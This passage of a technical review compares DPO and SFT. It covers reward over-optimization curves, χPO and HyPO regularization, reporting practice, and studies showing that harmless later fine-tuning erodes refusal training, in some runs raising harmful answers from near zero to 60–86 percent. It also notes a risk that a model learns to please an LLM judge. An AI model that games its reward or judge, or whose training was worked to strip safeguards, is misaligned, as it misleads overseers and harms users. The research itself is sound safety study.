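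*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

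Rafailov and colleagues fitted these win rates with a formula from the earlier work,

win rate = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so the best distance depends on constants that developers have to measure for their own model and data. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data support a hump more than they support this particular equation.

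The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest was more robust. IPO ended closer to the reference model than DPO did with the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimization. This suggests that a finite target may make training less sensitive to poor settings, but the comparison isn't exact because β has a different meaning in the two losses.

For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of correctly ordered pairs predicted the win rate. As the log-probability of preferred answers fell, win rates first improved and then declined, so some likelihood displacement accompanied better summaries.

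More recent experiments also show the decline. In tests by Pipano and colleagues, DPO's summaries became much worse with extra passes through the data. Of Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback models, the one with the higher divergence had the lower win rate, but the two runs also differed in β and learning rate, so they do not trace a full curve.

### Is the KL penalty too weak?

If a model gets worse as it moves away from the reference model, one response is to raise β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance whatever the value of β. They make a case that over-optimization happens because existing methods use the data badly, rather than being inevitable because the data lack information about many answers.

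Their argument depends on rare answers. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, so it almost never appears in the preference data, and training raises that probability to 10 percent. The KL divergence is only about 1.1, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.11. The change is worthwhile if the reward model overrates the answer by slightly more than 1 point, and the model has had almost no data from which to learn the answer's true quality.

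Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a model's answers by the average ratio

C = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π

The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, up to a constant factor. In the example it is about 10,000, so with the same coefficient the reward model would have to overrate the answer by about 10,000 points to offset the penalty. The penalty grows roughly as fast as the uncertainty about answers the data do not cover, which makes the method pessimistic about them.

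Their method, χPO, combines both penalties and, like DPO, needs no separate reward model. If the penalties have equal weight, repeating the derivation of DPO gives an implicit reward of

β · ( t + log t ), where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

If the modeled preference is 99 percent, β = 0.1, and the rejected answer keeps its original probability, the preferred answer must become about 10²⁰ times as likely in DPO but only 43 times as likely in χPO. When t is close to zero, log t dominates and the two methods behave almost alike, so χPO limits increases in an answer's probability much more than decreases.

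Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given model depends on that model's own C. Known guarantees for methods with a KL penalty depend on the largest C of any model that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised loss to DPO does not generally give χPO's stronger guarantee. Likelihood displacement is a separate problem, and a supervised loss can still reduce it, as in the refusal experiment.

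The theory assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the reference model generated both answers in every pair, but many public datasets contain answers from other models. A worst-case guarantee also does not show how much damage the KL penalty does in a typical run. In tests by Pipano and colleagues, χPO was far more stable than DPO but hardly improved on the starting model. A stronger penalty also has a drawback when the desired behavior is very rare at first, because making it 43 times as probable may change little.

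Another approach, HyPO, restores the KL penalty that DPO dropped. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to a fixed set of pairs and calculates the penalty on answers the model writes during training. The penalty covers answers outside the dataset and has its own coefficient, so developers can adjust how strongly it keeps the model close to the reference model without changing the β inside the logistic function. HyPO also brings back some of the extra computation of reinforcement learning, because the model has to keep generating text.

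### What to report besides β

The same β can lead to very different models. With β = 0.01 and the same Qwen3-4B starting model but different learning rates, Kruzhilov's runs ended at 0.54 nats per token on HelpSteer3 and 0.81 on UltraFeedback. Readers can't tell from β alone how far training went. They also need the optimizer, learning rate and schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data.

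The most useful addition is the KL divergence itself, measured on the trained model's answers to new prompts. Kruzhilov used 256 prompts with eight answers each, which needs little compute compared with training. Developers should report the divergence both per token and per answer, since a small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long answer.

Margins should be reported in nats, without the factor β, and with more than an average. At β = 0.0025, the average margin on new HelpSteer3 pairs was 152 nats, but the median was 87 and one pair in twenty exceeded about 700. Separate figures for preferred and rejected answers would show whether a margin grew because the preferred answer gained probability or because both answers lost it.

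A sweep should plot answer quality against the divergence at several checkpoints, with at least three seeds near the chosen setting. It should also include runs that vary β at a fixed learning rate and runs that vary the learning rate at a fixed β. Without both kinds of run, a difference between two values of β may only reflect how far each run got before it stopped.

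## How long preference-trained behavior lasts compared with supervised training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after preference training, for example to adapt it to a customer's task, so it matters how well the trained behavior lasts. Only experiments can show whether behavior trained with DPO or SFT lasts longer, because neither loss measures the effect of later training. Behavior trained with DPO might be more fragile, since the DPO loss can fall while preferred answers become less probable.

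### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and use the same prompts and preferred answers. The only difference would be that DPO also used the rejected answers. Both trained models would then go through identical further training, with several random seeds.

The amount of change is harder to match. Equal learning rates and step counts do not produce equal change, because the two losses have gradients of different sizes and directions. A better approach would be to try several settings for each method and compare models with about the same KL divergence from the starting model, measured on new prompts.

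The two models should also show the desired behavior equally often before the further training, but models with equal measured rates can still differ. Suppose one model refuses harmful requests 99 percent of the time and another 99.99 percent, and later training lowers the log-odds of refusing by 6 in both. The refusal rates fall to 20 and 96 percent. A test of 100 requests before the further training could have missed the difference, because the less reliable model had more than a one-in-three chance of refusing them all. Researchers can detect such differences by measuring the probability of refusal as well as counting refusals.

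None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

### Fixed refusals and grounded answers

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (November 2026) ask whether the wording of the target answers affects how long safety training lasts. Many models answer very different harmful requests with nearly the same sentence. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in only about 1 percent of answers.

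They call such refusals an outlier mode, meaning the text is improbable under the original model and hardly depends on the prompt. Their alternative is a grounded answer, which explains what is wrong with the particular request and redirects the user.

In the first experiment, a model learned to give a fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned to give a fixed, unrelated sentence. Within roughly 100 steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, including on harmful prompts it had not trained on. Grounded answers never came close to an exact match, but this doesn't show that the model learned them more slowly, because each prompt had its own target text and a good answer can use different words.

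They also measured how strongly each kind of target would change a model. They computed the gradient of the SFT loss for Llama-3-8B's output layer on four harmful prompts, without updating the model. The gradient norm is the length of this gradient.

| Target | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, unrelated text | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
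| Grounded answers | 1.23 | 7.3 |

The gradient for the fixed refusal was eight times as large as the one for grounded answers. If the losses are averages per token, the model assigned a typical token a probability of about 0.1 percent in the fixed refusal and 29 percent in the grounded answers. SFT produces larger gradients for improbable tokens, which helps explain why the model learned the fixed text so quickly. Answer length may also contribute to the difference in gradient size, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel when averaged over a long answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement doesn't separate the effects of length, grounding and probability.

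### Retention after supervised training

A large gradient at the start of training does not show how quickly the behavior will fade. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models with SFT on 9,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmful ones with safe target answers. The targets for the harmful prompts were fixed refusals, the usual answers of an instruction-tuned version of the same model, or grounded answers. They then gave all the models a second round of supervised training on harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after this second round.

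| Model | Fixed refusals | Usual answers | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on grounded answers gave the fewest harmful answers at both stages, but whether they also forgot less depends on the measure of forgetting. For Qwen, the share of harmful answers rose by 30 points with grounded answers and 26 points with fixed refusals. The corresponding rises were 60 and 63 points for Mistral, and 26 and 38 points for Llama, the only model with a large difference.

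Grounded answers look better if we divide the share of safe answers after the further training by the share before it. Qwen kept 58 percent of its safe answers with grounded targets and 50 percent with fixed refusals. The figures were 33 and 18 percent for Mistral, and 61 and 35 percent for Llama. By this measure, grounded answers lasted longer than fixed refusals in all three models, although in Qwen the usual answers lasted longest, at 68 percent.

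Another test used mathematics problems for the further training. Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6 to 16.2 percent with fixed refusals and from 67.7 to 34.2 percent with grounded answers. Grounded answers therefore helped by either measure, though most of the safety behavior still disappeared in some of these runs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use perplexity to compare possible targets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for text that a model predicts well. They measured the original model's perplexity on each trained model's answers to harmful requests. In each of the three settings, lower perplexity was associated with better retention, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all settings, the correlation was only 0.28, and further reductions brought little benefit once perplexity was below about 3. They describe perplexity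 as a way to screen targets, not as the cause of forgetting.

Explaining a refusal may also reveal information that a short refusal would leave out. The model trained on grounded answers gave usable harmful detail in 20.8 percent of its answers, compared with 23.5 percent for the model trained on fixed refusals. When the detail had to be more specific to count, the order reversed, with 5.2 percent for the grounded-answer model and 4.0 percent for the fixed-refusal model. The two models refused harmless but sensitive-sounding requests about equally often.

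### Retention after DPO

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues used different models, which already followed instructions, and compared two ways of choosing preference pairs. They did not test fixed refusals with this method. The standard pairs came from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. The alternative pairs came from 50 answers that each model generated for every prompt. Two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, selected a safe, helpful answer as preferred and usually the most harmful one as rejected. The table again shows harmful answers before and after further supervised training on harmless instructions.

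| Model | Standard pairs | Pairs from the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |

Every model ended with fewer harmful answers when trained on the new pairs, but the evidence that the safe behavior lasted longer is weak. The share of harmful answers rose more with the new pairs in both Alpaca and Vicuna. A similar proportion of safe answers survived with either kind of pair, at 25 and 29 percent for Mistral, 39 and 37 percent for Alpaca, and 56 percent in both cases for Vicuna.

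A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the preferred answer. The candidate answers for each prompt came from Alpaca itself, and only the rule for picking the preferred answer among the safe ones changed. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity led to 58.6 percent harmful answers after further training, compared with 61.0 percent for a random choice and 65.8 percent for the highest perplexity. The random choice had produced the fewest harmful answers immediately after DPO, at 11.9 percent, so early results did not predict how well safety lasted.

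With the main selection method, 13.3 percent of Alpaca's answers were harmful immediately after DPO in this experiment, compared with 58.1 percent in the paper's main experiment. Some other part of the procedure must have differed, and it had a much larger effect than the selection rule.

The SFT and DPO results are not directly comparable because the starting models, prompts and answers all differed. Even for Mistral, SFT started from the base model and DPO from the instruction-tuned one. The experiments show that safety behavior learned by either method can fade, and they give some evidence that the choice of target affects how much of it survives SFT. Zhang and colleagues also note that they tested only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, used no online method such as PPO, and did not study longer periods of further training or multi-turn conversations.

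*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) found that harmless later fine-tuning raised harmful answers from 0 to 67 percent in a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model. The increase was from 0 to 60 percent in a version SFT-trained on about 10,000 safety examples, and from 0 to 86 percent in one SFT-trained on about 256. The two SFT results differ from each other by more than either differs from the DPO result, so the amount or kind of safety data may matter more than the loss. The safety training also used a learning rate 20 times lower for DPO than for SFT, and two passes through the data instead of five.

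### What changes inside the network

Guo and colleagues argue that later training changes what a model does with its knowledge of which requests are harmful, rather than erasing that knowledge. In one of their SFT-trained models, they applied the output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. After the later training, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose from layer to layer, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose higher.

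They also found that ten safety examples could fully restore refusals after a short round of further training. This fits their explanation, but quick recovery doesn't prove that the old behavior survived, because models learn fixed refusals quickly anyway.

The evidence for where the change happens is less convincing. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the altered one at the start of its answer restored 97 percent of the difference between the scores for refusing and complying. But the output layer computes the next token's scores from that hidden state alone, so copying it would restore most of the difference even if the change had begun many layers earlier.

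They also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the network's weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity increased 11-fold after the further training, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions increased only 1.2-fold. They interpret this as a sign that the pathway to refusals had become fragile. But their measure is based on the gradients of the refusals' log-probabilities, which tend to grow when a text becomes less probable, so the increase may partly reflect the loss of refusals.

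Zhang and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's hidden states to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It was about 99.7 percent accurate for the base model and for the models trained on fixed refusals and grounded answers. Safety training therefore did not have to create this distinction. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier may have picked up differences in topic or phrasing.

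All these measurements were made on base models or models trained with SFT, so they don't show whether DPO changes the same parts of the network or whether its changes are easier to reverse. The 2024 work on likelihood displacement examined DPO's effect on hidden embeddings, but not how long the changes last.

### Reliability across reworded instructions

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how fragile models are to changes in a prompt. Its test starts from 541 instructions whose results a program can check, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words. Each instruction has nine variants, which rephrase it, add a compatible requirement, or change a detail such as the word count. A model scores a point only if it follows all ten versions, so one that follows each version 95 percent of the time, independently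 of the others, would score only about 60 percent.

SFT on about 6,600 further variants of the same instructions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score to more than 45 percent, while DPO on the same prompts produced a lower score than SFT. In a separate run, SFT on general instructions slightly reduced the score, so the benefit of SFT depended on the data.

The experiment used the same starting model and prompts for both methods, but the setup was unfavorable to DPO. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Dong and colleagues chose for the SFT experiments. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the rejected answers, and some of these may have been improbable for Qwen from the start. The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answers are already improbable.

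The choice of rejected answers was also a problem. When the larger model gave an answer that broke the instruction, the researchers rejected it. When all its answers followed the instruction, they rejected the longest. Both answers in those pairs were correct, so the model learned only to prefer shorter text. Dong and colleagues also suggest that a rejected answer may satisfy most of an instruction's requirements, so training against it also discourages what it did right.

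### Rewriting explanations of bad events

DPO did better in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), where Zhou, Zhu and colleagues trained language models to turn a statement such as "This failure proves I'm worthless" into a less self-critical explanation of the same event. They sampled several rewrites of each statement and had a language model score them from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The best and worst rewrites formed a preference pair if their average scores differed by at least half a point.

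The table shows the average change after DPO for two models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Gemma 3-4B, across three kinds of rewriting.

| Quality | Average change |
|---|---|
| Shift to a less harmful explanation | +0.57 |
| Avoiding exaggeration | +0.35 |
| Constructive coping | +0.75 |
| Coherence | +0.09 |

With the same configuration, SFT on the preferred rewrites improved the first three qualities only slightly and lowered coherence by 0.19. DPO improved those three qualities three to five times as much.

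Zhou and colleagues credit DPO's KL anchor for preserving coherence, but this is doubtful because DPO drops the separate KL penalty. A simpler explanation for DPO's larger gains may be that SFT teaches a model to imitate the best rewrites, which similar models could already produce, so the model has limited room to improve. DPO also moves the model away from the worst rewrites, and continuing in that direction can take it past the quality of the examples.

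The scoring also favored DPO, because language models both chose the training pairs and scored the results on the same four qualities, and only DPO learned from the low-scoring rewrites. Zhou and colleagues took seriously the risk that the model had learned to please the judge, and in a blind test of 100 pairs, a human expert preferred the DPO model's rewrites 84 times. This suggests that DPO improved the rewrites, but it doesn't test whether DPO was better than SFT. The study also didn't measure whether the improvement survived further training.

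### Consistent answers in formal reasoning

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) includes a control that the other comparisons lack. The experiment trained models to translate problems into logical formulas and check them with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A teacher model attempted each problem several times. SFT used the attempts that reached the right answer with meaningful support from Z3. DPO started from the SFT model and contrasted those attempts with ones that had failed or had weak support.

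The table shows how often a model answered a problem correctly in all four of its attempts, over 7,254 problems.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

DPO also preserved the models' existing abilities slightly better than SFT. Of the problems the smallest model had solved in all four attempts before training, it still solved 94.2 percent in all four attempts after SFT and 96.5 percent after DPO. For the largest model, the figures were 98.2 and 99.3 percent.

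These results compare SFT with SFT plus additional training, so the gain might come from the extra training instead of the pairwise loss. Ganguly and colleagues checked this for the smallest model by continuing SFT with the same amount of computation as DPO. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 problems from five difficult benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | All four attempts correct |
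|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| SFT on final answers only | 40.7% | 12.6% |

More SFT made the model as consistent as DPO did. DPO was 1.2 points ahead in average accuracy, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Training two models with equal computation also doesn't guarantee that they moved equally far from their starting point.

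The effect was much larger in the last row of the table, where the targets contained final answers without the steps that led to them. The share of problems with four correct attempts fell by 28 points. Finer choices about the targets mattered less. Dropping the checks for meaningful solver support, while still requiring the solver to return a result, lowered the share only from 40.9 to 40.3 percent.
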